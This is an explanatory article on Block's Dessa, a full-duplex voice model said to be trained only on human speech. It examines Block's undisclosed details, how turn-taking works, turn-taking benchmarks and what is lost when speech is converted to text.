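# Dessa, Block's voice model trained only on human speech

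## What Block announced and what it has not disclosed

Dessa is an artificial intelligence model that holds spoken conversations and can listen and speak at the same time. It comes from a small research lab at Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App. Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder and chairman, announced it on Friday 23 October 2026. The model shares its name with an earlier Toronto startup, whose former members founded the lab. Most voice systems learn language from written text at some stage, but Block says it trained Dessa only on recordings of people talking.

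Almost everything public about the model comes from a single web page, Block's *Dessa*, which is labeled a "research preview". AI companies use that label loosely. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* reported that the AI startup Thinking Machines announced a research preview of its own conversational models when neither the public nor business customers could use them. The company did at least promise a wider release within the year and cite gains on third-party benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

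Dessa is available only as recordings and through a small amount of private access. Anyone can hear people talking with the model in six titled clips on Block's page and in others on X. Block says that these are live conversations and that nobody steers the model. Block also chose which ones to publish, and *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* (Croucher, 2026) calls them hand-picked. The published conversations could be unsteered and still be better than Dessa's typical ones.

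Block is offering private access to AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm, but its terms are vaguer than some coverage implied. Caffier (2026), in *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model*, wrote that Block had "just released" the model and had already given a group of researchers access. Block wrote, "We're giving a small group of AI safety researchers early access," and followed this with an invitation to get in touch, so the group may still have been forming that day. SmartArena's Slovak report, *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026), also mentions a waiting list. According to IT之家's Chinese report, *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), the testing will concentrate on cases where a voice agent deceives people, but on its own page Block asks researchers for any risks it has not anticipated. Block has not said how many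 researchers it will admit, who they are, or whether they may publish what they find.

### The terms in Block's claim

Block's central claim is mostly a list of things the company did not use, so the claim means little to a reader who does not know what they are.

A text language model learns to predict the next piece of written text. Given the words "Shall I put the kettle", it assigns a high probability to "on". It can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly making a prediction and adding it to the text, which is how a chatbot answers a request for a recipe. Learning to predict well requires training on an enormous amount of text, from which the model also picks up grammar and a great deal of factual knowledge.

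A pretrained model has already been trained on other data, and a developer reuses its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as a starting point or a component. For example, a shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about returns can take a text language model that already handles English and train it a little further on the shop's own help pages. Voice developers often do the same on a larger scale, starting from a text language model and training it to handle sound.

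Many voice assistants are speech pipelines. When someone asks a kitchen speaker whether to take an umbrella tomorrow, one program turns the question into text, a text language model writes a reply without receiving the audio, and another program reads the reply aloud.

A speech-to-speech model, such as ChatGPT's voice mode GPT-Live, takes in audio and produces audio. The term describes only the input and output, and the model may still rely heavily on text in between or in training. DeepLearning.AI's article *one model talks another one thinks* describes how GPT-Live passes questions that need more thought to a separate model, GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while that model works.

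Full-duplex means able to listen and speak at the same time, as people can on a telephone call. Older voice assistants are turn-based and wait for the speaker to finish before they reply. The chipmaker NVIDIA has its own full-duplex model, PersonaPlex, and credits the ability to Moshi, an earlier model from the research lab Kyutai.

These properties are independent, so a model can be full-duplex and speech-to-speech and still have started as a text language model. Block also claims speech-only training, meaning training on recorded speech with no text and no model that was itself trained on text. SmartArena points out that this is the claim to examine, because other developers had already built models that listen while they talk.

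### What Block claims

Press accounts garbled several of Block's statements within a day, so its own page is the safer guide. The main claims there are these:

- Block trained Dessa from scratch on "nothing but human conversation", without text and without pretrained models. Every fact the model can produce therefore came from sound as well.
- Dessa is a full-duplex speech-to-speech model that can time its interruptions and its backchannels, the small "yeah" or "got it" with which a listener shows attention.
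- It registers and produces emotion directly, including sarcasm, laughter, a frustrated sigh and a voice cracking with sadness.
- It runs faster than real time, which means that the computer needs less than a second to produce a second of speech.
- It runs locally, on the user's own machine, if that machine is a MacBook Pro M4 Max or better.
- Training took a single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized computer for AI work, and hundreds of times fewer words than text language models need.
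- "As far as we know", Dessa is the first AI trained only on human speech with which a person can hold a realistic live conversation.

Block's page discusses speed and the laptop in separate sentences. EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026) combined them and reported that Dessa runs faster than real time on the MacBook. That is a natural reading because a model that fell behind on a laptop could not hold a live conversation there, but Block does not name the machine it used to measure the speed. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) makes a worse error about the training data, saying that Dessa learned from "thousands of times fewer words" than language models, where Block wrote "hundreds". The larger number probably came from a nearby sentence, in which Block says that a spoken word takes thousands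 of times more bytes to store than a written one.

Block's claim to be first is narrower than it sounds. It covers only models that combine speech-only training with realistic conversation, and there is no agreed threshold for "realistic". An earlier model trained only on speech could therefore fall outside the claim because its conversation was too stilted. Dessa is not the first full-duplex model or the first to work only in audio. Standard Intelligence had already released a full-duplex "audio-only" model, described in its *hertz-dev*, although "audio-only" does not rule out text somewhere in training. Block also says only that it knows of no predecessor, which is reasonable but weaker than saying there was none.

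Dorsey claimed on X that Dessa is "the most authentic full-duplex speech model ever built", a line that also appears at the top of the page. The claim comes with no measurement of authenticity and is best read as advertising.

### What Block leaves out

Block has not disclosed the model's size, which developers usually state as a number of parameters (roughly, the count of its weights). Standard Intelligence, for example, said in the first paragraph of its announcement that its model had 8.5 billion parameters. Without this figure, nobody outside Block can compare Dessa with models of similar size or judge how remarkable it is that Dessa fits on a laptop.

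Block has not described Dessa's architecture either, meaning how the model's parts are arranged and how sound passes through them. Some of the missing details bear directly on the central claim. Many speech models use an audio codec, which compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds it, and a codec is often itself a trained model. If Dessa has one, "no pretrained models" implies that Block trained the codec from scratch too, but Block does not mention the subject. IT之家 raises a related doubt about emotion. Several commercial voice generators control emotion through tags, which are labels in the script that mark a line as sad or amused, and Block has not made clear whether Dessa relies on some kind of tag. Written labels in the training data would be hard to reconcile with "no text".

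Text could also have influenced the training indirectly. A team with many recordings might use speech recognition to filter out those that are in the wrong language or too garbled to use. The model would still be trained only on audio, but a text-based tool would have helped select that audio. In its description of the training, Block neither confirms nor rules out this kind of filtering.

Block has disclosed almost nothing about the recordings. The page does not give the number of hours of speech or name a source. Recordings of paid volunteers, podcasts and telephone calls would all count as human conversation, but they differ a good deal in sound quality, how naturally people talk, and what the speakers expected to happen to their words. Block also has not disclosed whether the speakers agreed to this use of their speech. The page ends with a privacy notice, effective from 21 October 2026,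 but it covers only information about people who visit the website, not the voices in the training data. It expressly excludes Square, Cash App and Block's other services, which have their own notices.

Block has not listed the languages Dessa can speak. On the page, Block asks researchers how efficiently models of this kind could learn new languages, which hints that Dessa has not learned many. SmartArena adds that Block has not explained how it checked the quality of the recordings.

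Block has published no test results for Dessa. Its page gives no benchmark scores and no measure of how often the model gets facts right or interrupts at the wrong moment. The closest it comes to a comparison is a recorded conversation between Dessa and GPT-Live-1, whose developer, Block notes, has not reviewed or endorsed Dessa. SmartArena suggests that a proper test would check, among other things, whether the model stays quiet while a person pauses to think, remembers the earlier part of the conversation, and gives answers that are to the point. The site also warns that a smooth rhythm can hide a factual error. That seems right, and it is especially relevant to Dessa because the public evidence consists of short clips whose appeal is their rhythm. Block treats some of the most important questions as unsettled, and it hopes researchers will study, among other things, how efficiently such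 models learn language and facts compared with models that learn from text.

No release date appears on the page, and no commitment to release the model at all.

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. If outsiders had the model, they could measure its speed on a MacBook in an afternoon and its grasp of facts within days. But a model that started from text could sound exactly like one that didn't, so they couldn't verify the training claim by listening to the model or talking with it. Early testers may not be able to do more than that. Checking the claim would take the training code and data, or at least a technical paper detailed enough for other groups to try to reproduce. Nothing public contradicts the claim, but for now only Block's word supports it.

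### The position in early December 2026

Block promised on the page to share more recordings on X soon, and Ragavan Thurairatnam, the head of the Dessa lab, posted several there around the time of the launch. The press has added little since. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese article on Block's third-quarter results published on 18 November, mentioned Dessa in passing as a duplex voice model that the company had unveiled in late October. The article's AI news was Builderlab, a platform through which Block is selling its internal AI tools to other businesses. Dorsey spoke in favour of open-source software in connection with that business, but he did not promise to open up Dessa.

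Reporters had not mentioned a technical paper, downloadable weights or wider access by early December. The lab could have posted a paper on a preprint server or weights on a model-sharing site without reporters noticing, but it would have had little reason to keep quiet about either after so publicly inviting outside scrutiny.

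## Listening and speaking at the same time

In Dessa's published clips, the model often makes a sound while the other person is still talking. That is hard to do well because people time their conversations tightly.

### How people time a conversation

Usually one person at a time has the floor, or is the main speaker, and speakers switch quickly. Researchers measure the time from the end of one turn to the start of the next, counting overlaps as negative. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarizes a study of ten languages by Stivers and colleagues, in which answers to yes-or-no questions began 208 milliseconds after the question on average. Japanese speakers averaged 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers 469.

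Other studies report different averages, partly because their methods differ. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) collects figures for English that range from 236 to 480 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how young children learn to take turns, cites a later study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 milliseconds. Every overlap pulls the average down, so this low figure doesn't mean people reply almost instantly. Overlaps are common. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people start speaking a median of 151 milliseconds before the other person's turn ends.

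Even the slower figures leave too little time to start preparing a reply only after the other person stops. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites experiments in which speakers needed at least 600 milliseconds to plan a single word, and *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts a whole sentence at well over a second. People must therefore start planning while the other person is still talking, and guess when the turn will end.

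Listeners also speak without wanting to take the floor, using backchannels such as "mm-hm". A backchannel can start with the same sound as an interruption. "Yeah" may be encouragement or the first word of an objection, so the speaker has to judge from the tone and from what comes next.

### Why silence is a poor guide

A turn-based system has to detect when the user has finished speaking. Usually, a small program called a turn detector monitors the incoming sound, and the system starts work on a reply once the user has been quiet for a set time. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains the trouble OpenAI had with this method. The system cuts people off if the detector triggers too early and feels sluggish if it triggers too late.

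No fixed waiting time prevents both interruptions and slow replies. Someone trying to remember a name may pause for a second and a half, and a silence detector can't distinguish that pause from the end of a turn. In a test by He and colleagues, a speech pipeline with a half-second wait heard 30 sentences, each with a 1.5-second pause in the middle, and mistook every pause for the end of the turn. A two-second wait would have prevented this but delayed every reply by at least two seconds. Even with the half-second wait, replies were slow by human standards. They began 1.2 seconds after the user stopped, because the researchers allowed another 0.7 seconds for processing.

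Those test pauses were long. In an earlier benchmark, Talking Turns, a similar pipeline cut in during 37.1% of users' pauses. He and colleagues mention another pipeline that handles pauses well because it doesn't rely on a silence detector. But detecting the end of a turn more accurately doesn't help with backchannels, because a system that starts work only when the turn is over cannot say "mm-hm" in the middle of it.

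### Two streams of sound

A full-duplex model never has to wait for a finished turn. It works on two streams of sound, the user's and its own, and advances both in short slices. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, use slices of 80 milliseconds, which makes 12.5 a second. Block has not explained how Dessa does this, but published models follow roughly these steps:

1. An audio codec turns the newest slice of the user's sound into audio tokens, units of coded sound that a model can predict in the way a text language model predicts pieces of text.
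2. The model reads these tokens together with the earlier slices of both streams.
3. It assigns a probability to each possible next slice of its own, which might contain part of a word, a laugh or silence, and picks one.
4. The codec turns the chosen tokens back into sound, and the loudspeaker plays it while the next slice of the user's speech arrives.

If *u* stands for the user's slices and *m* for the model's, the model estimates P(mₜ₊₁ | u₁ … uₜ, m₁ … mₜ), the probability of its next slice given everything on both streams so far. The model can output silence, which is usually the right choice while the user is talking. The loop keeps running even when both sides are quiet, because otherwise the model could not respond to what comes next.

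A developer doesn't have to write rules for timing, because the model can learn it from recorded conversations. NVIDIA notes that these recordings must keep each speaker's audio separate. In them, a person who says "and then, um" tends to keep talking, and the other person tends to speak after a finished question.

Many of these models technically still alternate between listening and speaking. Goedecke, a commentator on AI, describes them as listening for 200 milliseconds, producing sound for 200 milliseconds, and so on. The slices are so short that the user experiences the listening and speaking as simultaneous.

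Here is an invented exchange in slices of 200 milliseconds, about one short word each.

| Start (seconds) | User's stream | Model's stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | I | silence |
| 0.2 | lost | silence |
| 0.4 | my | silence |
| 0.6 | keys | silence |
| 0.8 | silence | silence |
| 1.0 | silence | silence |
| 1.2 | silence | oh |
| 1.4 | but | no |
| 1.6 | Sam | silence |
| 1.8 | found | silence |
| 2.0 | them | silence |
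| 2.2 | silence | silence |
| 2.4 | silence | Great |
| 2.6 | silence | so |
| 2.8 | silence | where |
| 3.0 | wait | were |
| 3.2 | not | silence |
| 3.4 | all | silence |

The user pauses for 0.6 seconds after "keys". A half-second silence detector would have ended the turn at 1.3 seconds, and after 0.7 seconds of processing, the reply would have overlapped with "them". The full-duplex model produces a backchannel, "oh no", and goes quiet again. The "no" overlaps with "but", which does no harm because neither speaker is taking the other's turn.

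At 3.0 seconds the user interrupts with "wait". The model still says "were" because it generated that slice before any of "wait" had reached it. By the next slice it has received the new sound, and it falls silent. Slight overlaps like this are normal between people too.

At 12.5 slices a second, this method requires 750 choices a minute, and Chen and colleagues point out that one badly placed token, such as a word spoken when the model should be listening, can lead to a sequence unlike anything in the training data. Their own system therefore blocks moves that make no sense at a given moment. Other models, including Moshi, rely entirely on learned probabilities. *TurnBench* (2026) notes that full-duplex models don't directly expose their turn-taking decisions, so when one speaks during a pause, a tester cannot easily tell whether it mistook the pause for the end of the turn.

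### What full-duplex does not guarantee

A full-duplex model can take longer to reply than a turn-based system. *D2* (2026) reports tests in which the full-duplex model BayLing-Duplex took 5.57 seconds to start answering. In separate tests by Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* team, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live replied in 0.57 seconds, even though the lab says commercial voice services of this kind rely on turn detectors.

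Block's statement that Dessa runs faster than real time describes how quickly the model processes sound. Chen and colleagues explain that a full-duplex model has to process each 80-millisecond slice of sound within 80 milliseconds, or unprocessed sound piles up and the delay keeps growing. This speed doesn't determine how soon the model starts speaking, since it can also produce silence faster than real time.

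Letting the user interrupt doesn't require full-duplex either. A turn-based system can stop playing its reply whenever a detector picks up the user's voice, but it may also stop when the user only says "ok" or "mhm". In tests by He and colleagues, such backchannels disrupted half the answers of OpenAI's earlier GPT-Realtime-2.1, as one would expect if the system treats any voice as an interruption. They classify GPT-Realtime as full-duplex, although the service they tested waited for half a second of silence, so the label alone is of little use to a buyer. Their speech pipeline passed every one of these trials only because it does not listen while it speaks.

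Training a model only on speech does not make it full-duplex. A model trained only on audiobooks would count as speech-only, but its training data might not include a second speaker.

### Other full-duplex systems in 2026

OpenAI put GPT-Live-1 into ChatGPT on 8 July 2026 and opened it to outside developers on 10 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, stay quiet on request and translate live. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, a language-tutoring company, found the model interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. Language learners pause a lot, so this is the benefit one would hope for, though the figure comes from a customer and appears in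 a product announcement.

NVIDIA's PersonaPlex is smaller, at 7 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaPlex*, built it on Moshi and gave it three streams: the user's audio, its own audio and its own words as text. A developer gives it a written description of its role and a short voice sample. NVIDIA trained the released version on 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations and about 2,250 hours of synthetic ones scripted by text language models. NVIDIA found that the model got its manner of speaking from the real calls and its ability to follow a role from the synthetic ones.

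Thinking Machines Lab's model, TML-Interaction-Small, works in 200-millisecond slices and handles video as well as sound, so it can speak in response to something it sees, for example to count a person's push-ups. It has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time, and like GPT-Live-1 it hands slower reasoning to a second model. The company says it too trained its model from scratch, so training from scratch would not by itself set Dessa apart. TML-Interaction-Small does, however, read and write text.

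### How researchers score turn-taking

NVIDIA and OpenAI both report results on *Full-Duplex-Bench*, a test by Lin, Lian and colleagues (2025). Thinking Machines Lab reports scores on "FD-bench". *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that FD-Bench is the name of a different test, but the version numbers and scenarios that Thinking Machines Lab lists match Full-Duplex-Bench.

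The first version plays 727 recordings to a model and examines its audio output. Its main measure is the take-over rate, the share of cases in which the model starts a proper reply rather than staying silent or giving a backchannel. The rate should be low when the user has only paused and high when the user has finished or has interrupted. The test also measures how quickly the model replies, how often it gives backchannels, and how closely their timing matches that of human listeners.

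A model's reply rate and delay make sense only alongside how often it takes over when the speaker pauses. According to Roy and colleagues, Moshi replied to 94% of finished turns, with a delay of about a quarter of a second, but it also took over in 98% of pauses because it was talking nearly all the time. The released PersonaPlex replied to 91% of finished turns after 0.17 seconds and took over in 36% of synthetic pauses and 43% of real ones. An older version of Gemini Live took over in only 26% of synthetic pauses and 31% of real ones, but it replied to only 66% of finished turns and took 1.3 seconds.

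Small changes in the setup can change the scores a lot. The JSALT 2026 Conversational AI Simulator workstream's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* include two runs of PersonaPlex that differ only in the voice it was given. It took over in 23% of synthetic pauses with one voice and 64% with the other, while its average reply delay fell from 0.40 seconds to 0.02. Part of that drop may come from interrupting the user, because the benchmark counts a reply that starts before the user has finished as a delay of zero.

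In developers' own tests, their newer models score higher. OpenAI says GPT-Live-1 beats GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench by 30 percentage points. On version 1.5, which adds background voices and remarks meant for someone else, Thinking Machines Lab reports a score of 77.8 for its model, against 54.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 46.8 for GPT-Realtime-2.0, both with minimal reasoning. Version 3 adds tasks that require software tools, requested in real speech with hesitations. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* that a speech pipeline always took its turn but needed 10.12 seconds to do so. The fastest system, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, needed 4.25 seconds.

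He and colleagues, who published their own benchmark in November 2026, tested GPT-Live-1 and PersonaPlex on the same trials. The table shows the percentage each system passed.

| System | Gives backchannels | Waits through a pause | Starts its answer on time | Handles an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 | 60 | 77 | 97 | 93 |
| PersonaPlex | 83 | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 10 | 87 | 93 | 90 |
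| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 50 | 46 | 96 | 100 |
| Speech pipeline | 5 | 0 | 100 | 23 |

Each cell comes from 18 to 30 trials with synthetic voices, so small differences mean little. Some of the large differences are puzzling. For example, PersonaPlex typically took 3.3 seconds to answer in this test, about twenty times as long as in NVIDIA's test of the released model. The two tests used different voices, instructions and recordings, and given the JSALT result, any of these could be the cause.

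GPT-Live-1's figures need a larger correction. He and colleagues timed every system at the user's end, where GPT-Live-1's sound arrived about 1.5 seconds late because of the network connection. When they removed this delay by using the clock on OpenAI's server, the model's overall timing score fell from 86% to 56%. By that clock, it spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses, and in 21 of 30 turn-taking trials it began its answer 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user had finished. Much of its apparent waiting came from the delay, so the same model would talk over people more often on a faster connection.

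Voice models look less human on a harder test. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 4,691 short cases, more than half of them from recordings of real conversations. It did not include GPT-Live-1 or PersonaPlex. The four commercial models began a reply within the expected time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases, and the best of them gave a suitable backchannel in 3.8%. Raon-SpeechChat, an open model, reached 31% after training aimed specifically at backchannels. *DuplexAct* also checked whether a model's next action made sense. When a user asked for an answer already under way to be shortened or simplified, most models rightly kept talking, but they did what the user had asked in only about one in twenty of those cases.

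### How Dessa compares

Dessa can listen while it speaks, backchannel and interrupt at the right moment, but other developers had claimed or demonstrated each of these abilities before October 2026. Block writes that today's voice AI "can't keep up with human timing", which is a fair description of systems with silence detectors. Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that many newer systems also fall short. The description is less fair to GPT-Live-1, which had been in ChatGPT for more than three months by then.

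Dessa may still time its speech better than its rivals. If Block's account of the training is right, every pause and "yeah" in Dessa's training data came from a real person, whereas most of PersonaPlex's additional training used synthetic conversations. But nobody appears to have published a score for Dessa on Full-Duplex-Bench or any other test of turn-taking. An outsider with access to Dessa could run the 727 recordings through it on a laptop, where no network delay would hide a tendency to speak too soon.

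## What is lost when speech is turned into text

Block criticizes other voice systems for their bad timing and for converting speech into text, which in Block's words "throws away an incredible amount of information". It presents Dessa, which it says has never learned from text, as a way to avoid this loss.

### How a speech pipeline works

Suppose a traveler phones an airline, learns that the early flight is full, and says with a sigh, "Fine, put me on the later one." A speech pipeline processes this reply in four stages.

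| Stage | What it does | Typical delay (seconds) | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn detector | Waits for enough silence to treat the turn as over | 0.5 | The meaning of a pause, such as reluctance |
| Speech recognition | Writes down the words | 0.1 | The sigh, the tone, the loudness and the pace |
| Text language model | Writes a reply | 0.4 | Nothing more, but it has only the words to work from |
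| Speech synthesis | Reads the reply aloud | 0.2 | Any tone that would suit the reply but does not show in its wording |

The delays in the table add up to 1.2 seconds, the same total as in He and colleagues' test of a pipeline, but the table only roughly illustrates how the time after the silence is divided. Developers can shorten the wait by overlapping the stages, for example by having the system read out the first sentence while the language model writes the second. Looking up a booking makes the wait longer.

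Most of the loss happens during speech recognition. The transcript of the traveler's remark looks like simple consent, so the language model might write "Perfect, you're all set!" and the synthesizer might read it out brightly, without either program mishandling its input.

### Block's argument against text

Block doesn't set out its case formally, but the remarks on its page amount to this:

1. Current voice AI turns speech into text.
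2. Text drops emotion, stress and timing.
3. The loss makes conversation worse and can be dangerous.
4. So a model should learn from speech alone.

Block never quite states the argument's conclusion. It says it was also curious whether a machine could learn to talk as babies do, before seeing a written word, and that is a good enough reason to try the experiment whatever the faults of other systems. But the page also presents Dessa as a remedy for those faults, and that claim depends on the argument.

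Block's best example is the sentence "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code". (CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its chips.) A speaker can stress any of the eight words through pitch, loudness and length, and each choice implies something different.

| Stressed word | What the speaker implies |
|---|---|
| I | Somebody else said it |
| didn't | It is untrue that I said it |
| say | I only hinted at it |
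| she | I said somebody else stole it |
| stole | She may have borrowed it |
| my | She stole somebody else's |
| CUDA | She stole some other code of mine |
| code | She stole something else to do with CUDA |

All eight versions have the same plain transcript. Block uses the sentence to show what Dessa had to learn, but does not report testing the model on it.

### Which products still use pipelines

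By October 2026, the first premise no longer held for the leading products. GPT-Live-1 takes in audio directly, and *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* lists four more models from the first half of 2026 that listen and speak in real time: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5. Grok Voice 3.0, from Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), is also a speech-to-speech model.

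Pipelines are still common elsewhere. *推特创始人做了个“不识字”的AI，却很会说话* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes the great majority of voice assistants on the market as reading from a script written by a text language model, though it gives no figures. Suppliers also still sell the parts separately. xAI's *Grok Voice* page, for example, offers speech recognition and speech synthesis as separate services alongside the company's real-time model. Block's premise therefore fairly describes many everyday assistants, but not Dessa's closest rivals.

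Block could reply that a model can take in audio and still work much like a pipeline internally. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found good evidence of this in some smaller models that listen to speech and answer in text. Billa compared each of three open models with a pipeline built on the same text language model, so the two differed mainly in how they turned sound into words. One model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline when sorting news stories by topic. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript emerging in the models' internal calculations, and showed that the models needed this text information to answer.

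The resemblance was weaker in Qwen2-Audio, another open model, so the degree of hidden transcription varies between models. The only commercial model Billa tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times.

### What a transcript keeps

Billa gives a precise way to state the second premise. Let *A* be the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct answer to some question about what the person said. *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The value of the voice for that question is then

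ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

or what the audio reveals about the answer minus what the transcript reveals. The difference can't be negative, because the transcript comes from the audio. It is close to zero if the question is which city the traveler wants to fly to, and much larger if the question is whether the traveler is annoyed.

Block is right that a plain transcript loses information, but how much this matters depends on the task. Billa tested models on scenes from television comedies. The best pipeline, working from the words alone, chose the right emotion out of seven for 51.8% of lines from *Friends*. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the audio, scored 51.9%, so the sound apparently gave it no advantage. On sarcasm, where guessing would be right about half the time, the pipeline scored 60.0% and Gemini 68.1%.

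Readers can partly recover even stress from text if they have enough context. After "Did you say he stole it?", most readers would stress "she" in Block's sentence without being told to. *Knowing What to Stress* (2026) gave text language models a conversation and a sentence from it and asked them which word the speaker would stress. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 76.1% fully right, well ahead of the speech synthesizers in the same test. Context helps less when the stress itself conveys new information, as when someone says the CUDA sentence with nothing leading up to it.

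### Putting the voice back into text

A pipeline can mark stressed words in its transcript, and at least one benchmark suggests that this works better than giving a model the raw sound. For that benchmark, *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had a professional actor record sentences in two or more stress patterns, each with its own meaning. Their introduction uses a sentence similar to Block's example, "I didn't say she stole the money". Each system receives a recording and chooses between two interpretations, so guessing scores about 50%.

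| System | What it receives | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recording | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o | Correct transcript with correct stress marks | 86.2 |
| Pipeline with GPT-4o | Recording, which a first program transcribes and marks for stress | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o's audio version | Recording | 68.8 |

Of the two GPT-4o systems that start from a recording, the pipeline beat the audio version by almost 15 points, because a program built to find stress had already found it in the recording. Most of the other audio models scored close to chance. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the result refutes Block's statement that if you run speech through text, "all of that is gone", since what survives depends on what the transcriber writes down.

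Emotion tags do a similar job for the system's own voice. Given the word "sigh" in brackets, for example, the synthesizer sighs instead of reading the word aloud. IT之家 lists ElevenLabs v4 and Fish Audio Drama 3 among voice generators that rely on tags, and xAI invites developers to prompt Grok's voice with cues for whispering, sighing and laughing. In the airline example, the language model could tag its reply as apologetic, and the traveler would at least hear a suitable tone.

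In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) used tags to make artificial callers sound tearful, frightened or sarcastic. Five human listeners recognized the intended manner in all 15 of their judgments of the emotional clips. Stress seems harder to control. When Yosha and colleagues put asterisks around the word they wanted emphasized, the synthesizer often put the emphasis in the wrong place or left it out.

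Tags also have two limits that better synthesis would not remove. First, they are coarse. A label like "sad" covers everything from mild regret to grief, and a writer can't easily specify how a voice should change over the course of a sentence. Second, they affect only the output. A pipeline can use tags to produce a convincing sigh, but the user's own sigh is lost unless the speech recognition marks it.

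### Models that receive the voice and follow the words

Tests mostly show models that take in audio still relying on the words rather than the tone. This suggests that transcription is not the main reason models handle tone poorly.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions designed to separate words from voice. In one part, speakers say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. Working from the sound alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, it scored 15.7%, below the 32.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

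A newer model did little better in a test closer to conversation. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) synthesized 189 remarks in two tones each, such as angry and sad. They played one version to a model and asked which of two replies suited it. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When given both versions and both replies to match up, it scored 84.3%. It could evidently tell the tones apart, but it seldom used the difference unless the task drew attention to it. Telling it to focus on emotion and prosody (the pitch, stress, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech) raised the single-version score to 65.3%. Some items were hard for people too, with five human judges scoring between 62% and 100%.

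In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave audio models recordings paired with text that contradicted the voice, such as a woman's voice with a transcript describing the speaker as a man. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of cases. To find the cause, the researchers examined Qwen2-Audio, which had one of the strongest biases toward text. A simple classifier could identify the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the model's internal signals up to the point where they enter its language model, so the information had not been lost before then. When the researchers partly blocked the influence of the false text as the model wrote its answer, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%.

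A written claim is more likely to mislead a model than spoken words alone, and gender is easier to detect than sarcasm, so this experiment doesn't settle how models handle ordinary speech. In June 2026, Bartelds and colleagues ran a test closer to real use. They gave four commercial real-time systems (GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni) simulated phone calls in which the caller's tone should have changed the system's decision. One caller authorized an $8,400 bank transfer in a frightened voice, which can be a sign of coercion. Another agreed to volunteer at a food drive in a sarcastic voice. A third insisted while crying that nothing was wrong.

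The systems followed the words in 59 of the 60 calls. In the other, OpenAI's model did not approve a transfer requested in a frightened voice. Yet when the researchers played the opening lines and asked whether the speaker sounded frightened, sarcastic or distressed, three of the four systems could usually tell.

These results support Block's third premise in one respect. A system that ignores the voice can make harmful decisions, such as approving transfers for frightened customers. The effect on everyday conversation is milder but easy to notice. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) describes a Gemini audio model answering a user's joke and laughter in a flat, formal tone. But the same results undercut Block's explanation, since all of these systems received the sound, and that was not enough to make them act on it.

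Systems told to act on the voice can also flag calm callers. When Bartelds and colleagues told GPT-Realtime-2 to pay attention to how callers sounded, it flagged three of five transfers when the caller sounded frightened and three of five when the caller sounded calm. A stricter instruction not to go by the words alone if the caller sounded frightened or insincere worked better for transfers. The four systems together then flagged 15 of 20 frightened callers, and each approved four of its five calm callers. The stricter instruction made almost no difference to the other two kinds of call.

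### What pipelines do well

Pipelines have lasted partly because the middle stage can be any text language model, including the strongest one available, with its skill at reasoning and using software tools. A developer can replace that model in an afternoon without changing the other stages. Speech-to-speech products have narrowed this advantage by also drawing on text models. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, for example, passes hard questions to another model, which was GPT-6 Astra in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis.

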